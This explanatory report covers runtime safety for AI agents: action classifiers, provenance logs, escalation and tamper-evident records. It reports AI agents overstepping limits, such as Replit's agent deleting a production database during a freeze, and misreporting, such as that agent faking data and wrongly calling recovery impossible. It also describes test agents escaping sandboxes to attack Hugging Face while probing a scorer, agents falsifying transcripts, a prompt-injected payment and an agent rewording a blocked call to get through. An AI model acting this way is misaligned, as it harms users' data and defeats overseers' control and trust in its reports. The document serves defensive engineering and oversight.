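# Runtime safety for deployed AI agents: action logs, escalation to people and simulated attacks

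## What can go wrong when an AI agent acts, and which controls are meant to help?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools that act on real or simulated systems. It plans, acts, adjusts to the result and repeats this cycle until it finishes or needs something from a person, whereas a chatbot returns text and waits. Agents now write and run code, manage files, send messages and change live databases, often with nobody watching each step. Runtime safety means keeping agents from doing harm while they are in use. Three of its practical tools are logs that trace each action to its cause, rules for referring an action to a person, and simulated attacks on the agent before release.

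Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of a user who asks Claude, the company's model, to file the receipts from a business trip. The agent reads each photo, extracts the amount and vendor, picks a category and submits an expense claim through the employer's system. If that system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may pause and ask whether it should look up the expense policy. A tool call is a request to do something outside the model, such as opening a photo or submitting a claim. The model only produces text. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that passes it inputs, runs its tool calls and enforces permissions. For instance, it might block any claim that the user has not confirmed. The trajectory is the whole sequence of inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results in one run.

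A wrong answer does harm only when someone relies on it, so a reader has a chance to catch the error first. A tool call takes effect as soon as the harness runs it, and some effects, such as sending an email or posting a password on a public page, can't be undone. The harm also depends heavily on the environment in which the agent acts. Deleting data, for example, does far less damage when there is an hour-old backup than when there is none.

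### Four causes of a dangerous action

Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents with its agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the company's coding agent, distinguishes four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous:

- Overeager help. The agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. Asked to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a codebase), one agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, when the user may have meant only the local copies.
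- An honest mistake. The agent misjudges how far the effects reach, for example by taking a resource for a test copy when other people share it.
- Prompt injection. Someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. An email in the user's inbox might tell the agent to forward the last ten messages to a stranger.
- A misaligned model. The agent pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic's engineers wrote that they did not see this in practice. The nearest public example is probably the agents that broke into another company's systems in July 2026 while trying to cheat on a test.

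Some cases fit more than one category. One of Anthropic's agents, told to "cancel my job", tried to delete the running job with the most similar name, which could be overeagerness or a mistake. The cause hardly matters when the agent acts, because a harness can refuse the tool call either way, but it does matter when people later choose a fix. A filter on incoming text may stop the next prompt injection, but it will not stop an agent from guessing at names.

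### How often a check fails

An action classifier is a model that judges a proposed tool call and lets it run or blocks it. Such a check can err in two directions. Its false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks or flags. Anthropic tested its own classifier on 52 overeager actions from real sessions and on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees. In round numbers:

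| Actions tested | Blocked | Let through | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 dangerous | 43 | 9 | 17% false negatives |
| 10,000 ordinary | 40 | 9,960 | 0.4% false positives |

Lowering one of the two error rates tends to raise the other. The classifier works in two stages. The fast first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the dangerous actions, but it also blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones, which would make the agent tiresome to use. The slower second stage re-examines whatever the first one flags. It clears most of the false alarms but also lets through a few more dangerous actions.

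The sample is small, with nine misses in 52 cases, so a standard 95% interval for the miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The table also doesn't show how rare dangerous actions are in ordinary work, which affects the share of blocks that are false alarms. If one tool call in a thousand were dangerous, 10,000 calls would contain ten dangerous ones. The classifier would stop about eight of these and also block about 40 harmless calls, so roughly five blocks in six would be false alarms.

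Whether a 17% miss rate is tolerable depends on the alternative. Anthropic calls that rate a substantial improvement for users who had switched off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews each action.

### The Replit deletion, July 2025

Replit is an American company whose service lets people build software by describing it in ordinary language, a practice known as "vibe coding". In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was using Replit to build an app and posting about the experience.

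Two conditions made the accident possible. First, Replit at that time used a single database for preview, testing and production, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. SaaStr wrote afterwards that its team had never imagined such an arrangement. Second, nothing in the harness enforced the freeze Lemkin had declared, which barred changes without his permission. The freeze existed only as text in a conversation, where SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters.

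TechTarget dates the first serious trouble to 17 July, when Lemkin complained that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports. Then, during the freeze, the agent's database queries came back empty. The agent later said it had run the command `npm run db:push` without permission, according to a quote in 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*. PC Gamer reported that, by the agent's account, this command dropped the existing tables and replaced them with empty ones. The lost data included 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles.

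Lemkin learned of the deletion from the agent, which first reported that the database appeared empty and, when he asked, confirmed that it had deleted everything without permission. It also told him that a rollback was impossible, but on 19 July he wrote that the rollback had worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide listed database changes among the things a rollback reverts. SaaStr says the agent gave the false answer because it had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups.

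On 20 July Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible", in a post that NDTV reproduced. He announced automatic separation of development and production databases, a planning mode in which the agent could not change code, a refund and a postmortem. The Register reported that the agent broke another freeze the same day, seconds after Lemkin had posted that there was no way to enforce one.

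The harm was relatively modest. The records were real, but the app was a demo, and heise online estimated that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work. The explanation of the cause deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because it comes largely from the agent, whose list of steps included "I panicked instead of thinking". A language model generates such an account on request, as it does any other text, and the agent was also wrong about the rollback.

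### What each control could have done

Before the incident, Replit could have used adversarial simulation, running an agent in a test environment where a person or program tries to make it do harm. Nobody attacked Lemkin's agent, but a tester could have recreated its situation by declaring a freeze and making the database look empty, then counted how many runs out of a hundred ended in a destructive command. The test environment would also have needed to reproduce the shared database. A test with production data stored separately would have missed the most serious problem, which was that the agent could destroy that data.

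During the incident, the harness needed a trigger, a condition that makes it pause an action and refer it to someone, such as "any command that alters database tables during a freeze". It also needed an escalation path, the route from the trigger to a person with the authority to allow, stop or undo the action, here presumably Lemkin. Together these would probably, but not certainly, have saved the data. The word "delete" doesn't appear in `npm run db:push`, so a useful permission prompt (a request that the user approve or refuse one proposed action) would have needed an explicit warning that live records would be deleted. People also tire of such prompts, and Claude Code users accept 93% of them.

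Replit's own remedy confines the agent to a development database, so it cannot reach the live one and nobody has to make a judgment at the critical moment. Replit's documentation now describes a separate production database and instructs users to check that their app has no other database connection. As SaaStr noted, these measures do not enforce a code freeze.

A provenance log, which links each action to the inputs, permissions and people that led to it, would have helped Lemkin after the incident. It would have shown him the command, when it ran, the permission that allowed it and the instruction it violated, so he would not have had to question the agent. The rollback recovered the data, which a log alone could not have done. But Lemkin nearly gave up on recovery because his main source of information was the system that had just failed. He later told Fortune (2025) that he would now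 challenge such a claim instead of relying on it.

Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, is less hopeful, arguing that harm builds up over a sequence of individually plausible operations, so a user can approve forty-seven steps without ever authorising the outcome. That is a fair worry about long tasks, but it fits the Replit deletion less well, because by every account one identifiable command emptied the tables. Huang's story of a Meta researcher is a better illustration. Her agent, OpenClaw, began mass-deleting her email after its memory system dropped her instruction to take no action until she said so. She sent stop commands from her phone, but the deletions continued until she terminated the process by hand.

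### July 2026: agents under test break into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them off the open internet. From 8 July, agents exploited flaws in a package-installation service that the sandboxes could reach and got onto the internet. They found login credentials that users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, had left exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of that company's production systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on an unsanctioned message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI detected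 suspicious activity on 19 July and disclosed its part two days later.

This was a test run without production safeguards, so it applies only partly to deployed products. OpenAI's technical report states that the models lacked the company's deployed cyber safeguards, its system prompts (the standing instructions a product gives its model) and its automatic review of actions. The model that drove most of the activity was a research prototype not intended for release. OpenAI later built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure in this kind of test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this tendency can drop more than a hundredfold with the production ChatGPT harness and system prompt. The word "can" suggests a favourable case, and OpenAI designed the evaluation with hindsight. Even so, such a large drop suggests that the behaviour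 depends heavily on things outside the model.

### The case for runtime controls, and the objection

Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, argue more generally that training alone cannot guarantee what an agent does, so the harness must block bad actions and require evidence of good ones. Training steers a model by a learned score that stands in for human preferences, and the model can drift towards whatever scores well. Training data is also finite, so a deployed agent can meet inputs from users and the internet that the data didn't cover. Training therefore produces only a statistical tendency, and its failures can go unnoticed. A rule such as "ask a person before running any shell command" can fail too, but engineers can observe the breach and fix it quickly.

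The less familiar half of the proposal is its demand for evidence, which Ng and colleagues call hard if a fixed procedure can check it without trusting the agent, and soft otherwise. For example, a fresh run of the tests is hard evidence, but an agent's statement that its code passes them is soft. In their worked example, an agent repairing a bug may read files and run tests freely but needs human approval to delete files or push code to a shared server. The harness accepts the repair as finished only when the trajectory contains the change, the test run, its output and a saved version that ties them together. Of the twelve public agent systems and harnesses they examined, eleven captured tool outputs, but only two documented a requirement for such evidence before work is accepted as finished. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that evidence checks come too late to stop destructive actions, so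 only a control that blocked the action beforehand would have protected Lemkin's database.

Ng and colleagues' main empirical support is a survey of 52 public incidents from 2016 to January 2026. They coded 40 as fully preventable by a working harness, 11 as partly preventable, and one as chiefly a matter of the model's internal goals. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the coders asked whether a harness that worked would have helped, which is close to assuming the answer. The public record is also unreliable in places. Ng and colleagues write that Replit's agent created 4,000 fake users to hide the deletion, whereas The Register lists the fictional records as a separate error. They treat the survey as evidence of a recurring pattern, not as causal proof for each incident.

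Runtime checks can inherit the weaknesses of the models and people that run them. Anthropic's classifier is itself a language model, and in most of the misses that the engineers examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. Human approvers get tired, and records can be false. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents grow more capable.

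The usual approach is to combine several checks, but how much this helps depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose two checks each miss 17% of dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, about 3% of dangerous actions get past both. If they miss the same actions, the second check adds nothing. The simple form of the formal result in Ng and colleagues assumes that each monitor watches a different kind of event. In practice, an agent, a classifier and a tired user may all misread the same ambiguous request.

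Designers can make controls partly independent of the agent. Anthropic withholds the agent's own prose from its classifier so that the agent's arguments cannot lead it to a bad decision. Eric Brandwine, an engineer at Amazon, argued in SC Media's *Hugging Face 'attacker' revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox* that security boundaries must be in the infrastructure, outside the agent's reasoning. A separate production database is one such boundary. OpenAI's sandbox was another, but the agents found flaws in it that its operators had not known about.

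## What must a log record so that an action can be traced to its cause?

A log from the harness would have been a better source on the Replit deletion than the agent's own account, but only if it recorded more than commands.

Suppose a company's AI agent handles invoices for Maria, an accounts clerk. It receives an email that appears to come from a paper supplier, with an invoice for £4,800 and a note that the supplier has changed banks. The agent reads the email and looks up the supplier record, which still lists the old account. Maria approves the payment, and the agent sends £4,800 to the account in the email. Weeks later, the real supplier asks for its money.

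How much the company can now find out depends on what it logged:

- An activity log records what happened. At 09:21, £4,800 went to an account ending in 9134.
- Attribution adds who did it. The accounts agent made the payment on Maria's behalf.
- Provenance adds the inputs and permissions behind the action. The account number came from the email, the company's rules required approval for that amount, and Maria gave it.

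With the activity log alone, the company knows that the money is gone. Attribution might lead it to blame Maria or switch off the agent. With provenance, the company can trace the payment to the email and then search for other payments that relied on the same sender.

### The PROV model

The standard vocabulary for provenance is older than today's AI agents. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published PROV in 2013 as a general way to describe how a piece of data or a physical object came about. Moreau and Missier (2013), in *PROV-DM*, the part of the standard that sets out the data model, build everything from three types:

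- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as an email or one version of a supplier record.
- An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. Sending a payment is an activity.
- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, for an entity or for what another agent does. It can be a person, an organisation or running software.

Maria and the accounts agent are therefore both agents in PROV's sense. From here on, "responsible party" means an agent in PROV's wider sense, and "agent" on its own still means an AI agent.

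Relations connect the types. Their names are in the past tense because they describe what has already happened.

| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| used | An activity began to make use of an entity | The payment used Maria's approval |
| was generated by | An activity finished producing an entity | The bank transaction was generated by the payment |
| was derived from | One entity changed into, or helped to form, another | The account number was derived from the email |
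| was associated with | A responsible party had a role in an activity | The payment was associated with the accounts agent |
| was attributed to | An entity came from a responsible party | The email was attributed to its sender |
| acted on behalf of | One responsible party did something for another | The accounts agent acted on behalf of Maria |

The difference between "used" and "was derived from" matters most for AI agents. Moreau and Missier give the example of an artist who mixes some paint that never reaches the canvas. The activity of painting used that paint, but people wouldn't normally say the picture was derived from it. Derivation requires a chain of use and generation, but the first thing must also have influenced the second. PROV doesn't specify how to establish that influence. In ordinary software, a programmer can usually determine it from the code, but any text in a language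 model's input might have affected the output.

*PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends the PROV standard to workflows that AI agents steer. Earlier work extended PROV to multi-agent software, but it predates today's agents and lacks concepts they need.

### Traces, spans and what they leave out

Most engineers will first encounter a different format, OpenTelemetry. This open-source project standardises the data that programs emit about their own operation. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time and descriptive fields. Each span except the first points to a parent span, and the spans of one request form a trace.

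OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* describes an AI agent's trace as a tree. A span named `invoke_agent` is at the top, with a `chat` span below it for each call to the model and an `execute_tool` span for each tool call. Handling the invoice would produce one `invoke_agent` span, three `execute_tool` spans (for the email, the supplier record and the payment) and several `chat` spans between them.

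This tree shows the order and duration of steps, so an engineer can see that the agent read the email before it paid, but not that the account number came from the email. A span has only one parent, but a payment can depend on an email, a database record, an instruction and an approval at once.

The default settings leave out even more. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes a tool call's arguments and result "opt-in", so the software omits them unless someone switches them on. With the defaults, the span for the payment would contain the tool's name, the duration and any error, but not the amount or the account.

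The conventions are also unfinished. The project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 so that they could develop at their own pace. Boyu Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reported that as of 21 August they still had the status "Development" and no official release. On 12 November, OpenTelemetry said that each new agent framework still required someone to find where to attach the recording code, map operations to the conventions, test the result and keep it up to date. Field names can still change, so a company that searches its logs by those names should also record which version of the conventions it used.

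### The fields of one record

A full record of the payment needs the fields below. The last column shows what the conventions offered before the June move, according to their tables for tool calls and to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*.

| Field | Entry for the payment | OpenTelemetry field |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Accounts agent 3, version 2.1 | Yes, where available |
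| Model version | Exact name of the model that responded | Yes, recommended |
| Task | Maria's standing instruction to pay supplier invoices | Opt-in, as message text |
| Inputs and their origin | Email 118, from an outside sender; supplier record, version 14, from the company database | Text opt-in; identifier for a data source |
| Tool and arguments | `send_payment`, £4,800, account ending in 9134, invoice 207 | Tool name recommended; arguments opt-in |
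| Result | Bank accepted the order at 09:21, transaction 5561 | Errors yes; result opt-in |
| Permission decision | Approval required, because the amount exceeds £1,000 | None |
| Policy version | Payment rules, version 7 | None |
| Approver | Maria, at 09:20, for exactly these arguments | None |

A company can fill the three gaps at the bottom by adding its own fields. But two companies that do this separately will probably do it differently, which will make their records harder to join when their agents deal with each other.

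The version numbers are easy to neglect, but without them an investigator could misjudge what the agent saw and what the rules allowed, because someone may since have corrected the supplier record or lowered the approval limit. The approver's entry also needs the exact arguments, because "Maria approved a payment to the paper supplier" would be true whichever account received the money.

When the harness writes its record also matters, because if it waits until the bank replies, a crash between the payment and the record leaves the payment with no trace. In *Agent libOS* (Yingqi Zhang, 2026), a research system for running long-lived agents, the harness records the intended call before it contacts an outside service and records the outcome afterwards. If a crash occurs between the two records, the outcome stays "unknown" and the system does not blindly repeat the call. This prevents a second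 payment when the harness never received confirmation of the first.

### Tracing the payment back to the email

In PROV's terms, the payment was the last of five activities:

1. The agent read the email. This used email 118 and generated a copy of its text in the model's input.
2. The agent looked up the supplier. This used version 14 of the supplier record and generated a copy of it.
3. The model proposed a payment. This used both copies and Maria's standing instruction, and it generated the arguments of the tool call.
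4. Maria reviewed the proposal. Her decision used the arguments and generated an approval.
5. The harness paid. This used the arguments and the approval, and it generated the bank transaction.

An investigator starts from the bank transaction and follows the links backwards. The payment generated the transaction and used the arguments, which the model's proposal had generated. The proposal used the email, the supplier record and the instruction, which leaves three links to check. Only the email contains the account number ending in 9134, so the investigator can reasonably add a link showing that the number was derived from the email. The email is linked to an outside sender.

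The amount is harder to trace. If the supplier record lists an open order for £4,800, the same figure appears in two inputs, and comparing text won't show which one the model took it from. A good log therefore also records how each link was established. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a system that checks agents' actions as they run, marks each link as exact, known only at the level of the session, or heuristic.

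A log that correctly links the payment to the email shows what caused the payment, but not whether the email was good evidence for making it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things that logs tend to mix up: what happened, what influenced the outcome, and what evidence supports it. For example, a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without being evidence for anything. Here the email caused the payment to go to the new account, but an unverified email is poor evidence that a supplier has changed banks. An auditor needs to know the cause to explain the loss, and the strength of the evidence to judge whether the agent should have trusted the email.

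There is no good measure yet of how reliably current systems find the right source. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and found no benchmark in their catalogue that tests the complete chain. They may have missed one, because they found the works by following citations from fifteen starting works.

### Delegation and shared credentials

Suppose the accounts agent hands the job of paying the invoice to a payments agent. A log that names only the payments agent would not show who gave it the job. PROV would also record that the payments agent acted on behalf of the accounts agent, and that the accounts agent acted on behalf of Maria.

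Moreau and Missier define delegation so that the party that delegates a task keeps some responsibility for the outcome. In their example, a student publishes a web page about a university department. It may matter a great deal that the department asked for the page, even if it doesn't matter which student published it.

PROV describes delegation but doesn't limit it, whereas Agent libOS does. Each permission in Agent libOS is a record with a resource, the operations it allows, an issuer, a holder, the delegations it came from and, optionally, an expiry date or a maximum number of uses. An agent can pass on a permission in full or narrow it, but can never widen it. If the accounts agent may pay suppliers up to £5,000, it could give the payments agent permission to make one payment of £4,800 to one account. If the payments agent then believed an email telling it to send more money to a different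 account, the harness would block the payment.

Yingqi Zhang's design has two further rules: a person's approval cannot make up for a missing permission, and a log entry never counts as a permission. An agent that finds an old approval in the log therefore cannot reuse it. In tests of the full system on 33 tasks, unauthorised effects and wrongful denials were each 0 of 119. Such tests mainly check that the rules work as designed, so they are weak evidence about agents in ordinary use.

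An action can't be reliably traced to its source when several programs share credentials. If the accounts agent, the payments agent and a nightly script all use the same secret key to reach the bank, the bank's log records them under one name. The harness may keep its own record, but only of calls that passed through it. The shared key also gives every holder the same powers, so the accounts agent can't pass on a key with fewer powers, and the company can't cut off one agent without cutting off the rest.

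The problem is worse when an agent uses a person's login, because its actions then appear under that person's name. The credentials that OpenAI's agents found in July 2026 belonged to Hugging Face users. A log that identified actors only by their credentials would have pointed to those users instead of the agents. The remedy is a separate credential for each agent, preferably one that names the person who delegated the task and expires when the task ends.

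### Blocking an action by the origin of its data

The harness can also use provenance to block a payment before it happens. It labels incoming data by origin, for instance "outside email" or "company database", and checks the labels on a tool call's arguments before running the call. One rule might forbid payments to any account number that comes only from an outside email, so that nobody has to judge whether the email is convincing.

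Researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan described AGATE in September 2026. Before an action runs, AGATE checks separately whether someone with authority has permitted it and whether the data in it may go to that destination. Fixed rules make both decisions, so no language model has to judge whether the user consented, the step where Anthropic's classifier made most of its errors.

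AGATE takes permissions only from the operator's settings and from approval events in the harness. A sentence in a document such as "the user has approved all refunds" creates no permission, even if the agent finds it persuasive. An approval covers only one session and the exact arguments approved, and by default it expires after 30 minutes or three uses. If Maria approved £4,800 to the account on file and the agent then switched the payment to the account in the email, her approval would not cover the new call. A second request with the same target also needs a new approval, even if the first has uses left.

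For the check on data, AGATE stores fingerprints of 12-character pieces of the text that an agent reads, along with each text's origin. When a tool call would carry data across a boundary the operator has set, AGATE compares the call's arguments with the stored fingerprints. A match identifies the data's origin, and the operator's policy determines whether data from that origin may go to the call's destination. An international bank account number is longer than 12 characters, so one copied from the email would normally match.

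The case for such a check is fairly strong because agents often fail to notice an attack that looks routine. Without AGATE, agents carried out the attack in 12 of the 46 runs in which the text exposed the attacker's story, and refused in 24. When the wording was ordinary, they carried it out in 23 of 52 runs and refused in 9. Zhang and colleagues used different scenarios and judging procedures for the two sets, so the difference is only suggestive.

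The evidence that AGATE stops attacks is weaker. In twelve scenarios with business tools, agents called the targeted tool in all twelve on a harness where AGATE only recorded its findings, and in two on a harness where it could block. But the two harnesses are different products, and in those rounds the instruction that carried the scenario's content into the agent's input reached only the recording harness. Some of the attacks may therefore never have reached the agents on the blocking harness.

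One of the two calls was legitimate work. In the other case, AGATE blocked a request to permanently delete a simulated mailbox. The agent then rewrote the parameters, and a later call to the deletion tool got through.

In later rounds Zhang and colleagues varied how many tools the operator had declared as allowed in the same twelve scenarios, this time only on the harness that could block:

| Tools declared as allowed | Requests denied | For missing permission | Because of the data |
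|---|---|---|---|
| 22 tools | 28 | 5 | 23 |
| Only those each scenario needed | 21 | 5 | 16 |
| None | 19 | 11 | 8 |

The table counts denied requests, and one agent can produce several by retrying, so a lower total is not necessarily better or worse. It also shows that allowing more tools makes the system rely more on the data check, which the agent got around in the mailbox case.

AGATE also denied eight requests across six of eleven harmless file-processing scenarios. Five denials came from legitimate reuse of text, two from confusion between files with similar names, and one correctly applied the operator's rule. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many tasks failed as a result, and eleven scenarios are too few to establish a rate.

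Engineers can probably fix the confusion over file names. Zhang and colleagues had already removed four other false denials by ignoring fields that only describe a command. Legitimate reuse is a harder problem. An agent that summarises a report copies words from one place to another, and so does an agent that leaks it. The text alone isn't enough to tell the two apart, so the operator has to say in advance which flows are acceptable.

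### What a log cannot capture

Matching by text fails when the text changes. Zhang and colleagues say that rewriting, translation and inference can defeat their check. An agent might also defeat it during ordinary work, for example by summarizing a supplier's letter in a short note that shares no 12-character sequence with the original.

Agent libOS avoids this weakness by having the runtime carry labels along with the data, however the data is worded. The labels also stay on messages between agents, so an agent can't remove them by passing the text through another agent. The drawback is that labels accumulate. If everything an agent writes after reading an outside email counts as outside data, the harness will soon restrict most of what the agent does.

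A second limit is that the harness can record every word that enters and leaves the model, but not which of those words led to the action. For example, the log does not show why the agent preferred the account in the email to the one on file. The agent's written reasoning may help but, like the Replit agent's explanation of the deletion, it may also be wrong.

A better test is to repeat the model call without the email's note about the new bank. If the agent then pays the old account, the note probably caused the switch. Because a model can give different answers to the same input, the investigator should run both versions several times. The test also requires the full original input, which the default logs don't keep.

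Some effects happen where the harness can't detect them. During one AGATE deployment, an effect occurred about 25 seconds after a tool call had finished, and the log held no event for it. In the main tests, AGATE's logs contained 334 of 376 expected stages (89%) on one harness and 328 of 376 (87%) on the other. Some of the missing stages had never occurred because a policy had blocked them. A gap in a log is therefore ambiguous. OpenTelemetry pointed out in November 2026 that an empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. Tampering can also leave a gap.

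### Cost and privacy

OpenTelemetry leaves content out by default because of storage costs, legal requirements and the need to control access to users' data separately from access to operational data.

Suppose a company runs its agents 10,000 times a day. AGATE recorded 14,165 events in 252 test runs, so assume about 56 events per run, each taking one kilobyte without content. Assume also that each run calls the model 20 times and that every call includes the whole trajectory so far. The input grows steadily to 60,000 tokens (word fragments of about four bytes each) and averages 30,000 per call.

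| What the company keeps | Per run | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events without content | 0.06 MB | 0.6 GB | 0.2 TB |
| Events, with each text stored once | 0.3 MB | 3 GB | 1.1 TB |
| Events, with the full input of every model call | 2.5 MB | 25 GB | 9 TB |

The full version is so large because each model call repeats the text of earlier calls. Storing each text once and referring to it reduces the total size about eightfold without losing information, provided the log also records which texts each call included. OpenTelemetry recommends a similar arrangement for live systems, in which the content is stored separately and the spans contain references to it.

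At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, even nine terabytes would cost about $180 a month. The same agents would process six billion input tokens a day, which would cost $600 a day even at ten cents per million. The cost of storage is therefore a poor reason for this company to log less. But real tasks can be much longer than AGATE's tests, and images or screen recordings take far more space than text. Services that index logs for quick searching also tend to cost more than plain storage.

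Privacy is the more serious objection. A full record of the invoice payment includes the supplier's bank details, Maria's name and the entire email, including any parts unrelated to the invoice. If the agent reads a password, the log may contain that too. Each log is another copy of this material, often in a system that more engineers can access than can access Maria's inbox.

Separate storage also helps here, because the company can let engineers see the trace while only a few investigators can open the texts. The company can also replace a text with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from it. An investigator who still has the email can then confirm that it is the one the agent read. But hashes protect short values poorly. For example, a computer can quickly try all hundred million possible eight-digit account numbers.

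If the law or its own rules require the company to erase the email, the log can still keep the references to it. An investigator could still establish that the payment came from email 118, but could no longer read what the email asked for or repeat the model call to test the email's influence.

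## Can a log be trusted, and can anyone find the failure in it?

The log that traced Maria's payment to email 118 is useful only if its entries haven't changed since the harness wrote them and someone can find the right one. Cryptographers found ways to detect later changes to a log long ago. Finding the step where an agent went wrong is harder. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, investigators had other AI models do most of the reading.

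### Hash chains

Even a small change to a piece of data gives it a completely different hash, or fingerprint. In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers the entry itself and the previous hash. Here are four entries for Maria's payment, with invented hashes of four characters (real ones are much longer):

| Entry | Content | What the hash covers | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent read email 118 | Entry 1 | 3f9a |
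| 2 | Agent proposed £4,800 to the account ending in 9134 | Entry 2 and 3f9a | b27c |
| 3 | Maria approved | Entry 3 and b27c | 60e1 |
| 4 | Harness paid | Entry 4 and 60e1 | d845 |

Someone who wanted to hide the mistake might change the account number in entry 2 to the one on file. Entry 2's hash would then no longer be b27c. Because entry 3's hash covers b27c, it would change too, and so would the last one. An auditor who had noted d845 on the day of the payment could recompute the chain and see the mismatch.

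The auditor's note is essential because anyone who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute all its hashes, making the altered chain internally consistent. Only comparing the chain with a hash that someone else already holds will reveal the change.

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a way to protect logs on a machine that only occasionally contacts a trusted one. The logging machine seals each entry with a secret key, derives the next key by a calculation that nobody can reverse, and erases the old key. The trusted machine has the first key and can derive the rest from it. An intruder who takes over the logging machine finds only the current key, so he can delete old entries but can't forge replacements. The trusted machine will detect the gap the next time the two communicate.

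This reveals a deletion but doesn't prevent it. Preventing deletion requires a medium that nobody can overwrite, and Schneier and Kelsey suggest options such as paper printouts. They note that Cliff Stoll, who tracked a hacker in the 1980s, attached a printer to a networked computer for this reason.

### Merkle trees

A long chain is slow to check. To prove that one entry belongs to a chain of a million, the keeper of the log has to supply a hash for every later entry, half a million on average. A Merkle tree reduces this to about 20 hashes.

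A program builds the tree by hashing each entry, then hashing those hashes in pairs, and repeating this until a single hash remains at the top. *Verifiable data structures*, from transparency.dev, illustrates this with four records. If the hashes of Maria's four entries are A, B, C and D, the program combines A and B into AB, C and D into CD, and then AB and CD into the top hash.

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the keeper supplies the entry and two hashes, D and AB. The auditor then:

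1. computes C from the entry;
2. combines C with D to get CD;
3. combines AB with CD and compares the result with the top hash she already holds.

If anyone had altered entry 3, the results would differ. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of *n* entries needs about log₂ *n* hashes. A million entries need 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each, and a billion need 30.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) tested a version of the tree on 80 million events. The proof that a given event was in the log took up 3 kilobytes, whereas an ordinary hash chain might need 800 megabytes. The program logged 1,750 events a second on a single processor core, while the company in the last section's cost estimate would produce between six and seven a second.

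Crosby and Wallach also worried that the keeper of the log might show different histories to different auditors. Their tree therefore supports a second kind of proof, which shows that two top hashes from different times record the same history up to the earlier one. Auditors have to compare the top hashes they received and demand this proof, because tampering goes undetected if nobody examines the log.

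Certificate Transparency uses such trees on the public internet. Its open logs list the certificates that browsers use to tell a genuine website from an impostor, so a bank can look for certificates that someone obtained in its name. Google distinguishes the checks that every user of such a log can make from a full audit, which requires downloading the entire dataset. It expects only a small number of dedicated auditors to do full audits.

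A company's agent log is private, so no outsider will volunteer to check it. The company has to send the top hash to someone outside, perhaps its external auditor, at regular intervals. An entry is unprotected until an outsider holds a hash that covers it. If the company sends the hash once a day, a person who controls the log can still rewrite up to a day's entries unnoticed.

### What the seals leave open

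Hashes show that nobody has changed an entry since the outsider received the hash, but not that the entry was true or complete to begin with. Crosby and Wallach concede that a malicious program could insert garbage into their log. If the accounts agent wrote its own log and entered "Maria approved" without asking her, the chain would preserve the false approval just as it would a real one. If the agent never wrote an entry for the payment, every hash would still match.

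The same limit applies to a machine that an intruder controls. Schneier and Kelsey state that no security measure can protect the entries written after a takeover, because the machine will then write whatever the intruder wants.

The log has to be out of the agent's reach, so the harness should write it using credentials the agent doesn't have and immediately send each entry to a separate machine that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. Schneier and Kelsey point out that the problem they address disappears when a reliable, fast connection to a trusted machine is always available. Most companies' agents work over a network, so the harness can usually send entries immediately. Hash chains and trees then mainly guard against tampering by the people who run the log server.

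It also helps if someone else keeps a second record. The bank has its own entry for Maria's payment, so if the harness had logged £480 and the bank £4,800, the two records would not match. A second record can also expose false information that the harness received. If the bank's system wrongly reports that a payment failed, the harness will log a failure, but the bank's own entry can show that the payment went through.

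Tamper-evident traces seem to be uncommon. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 papers and standards and found little reporting of them, though companies may use them privately more than this literature suggests.

### Altered records in July 2026

The evidence that agents will interfere with their own records comes from the Hugging Face attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their finding and OpenAI's look hard to reconcile at first:

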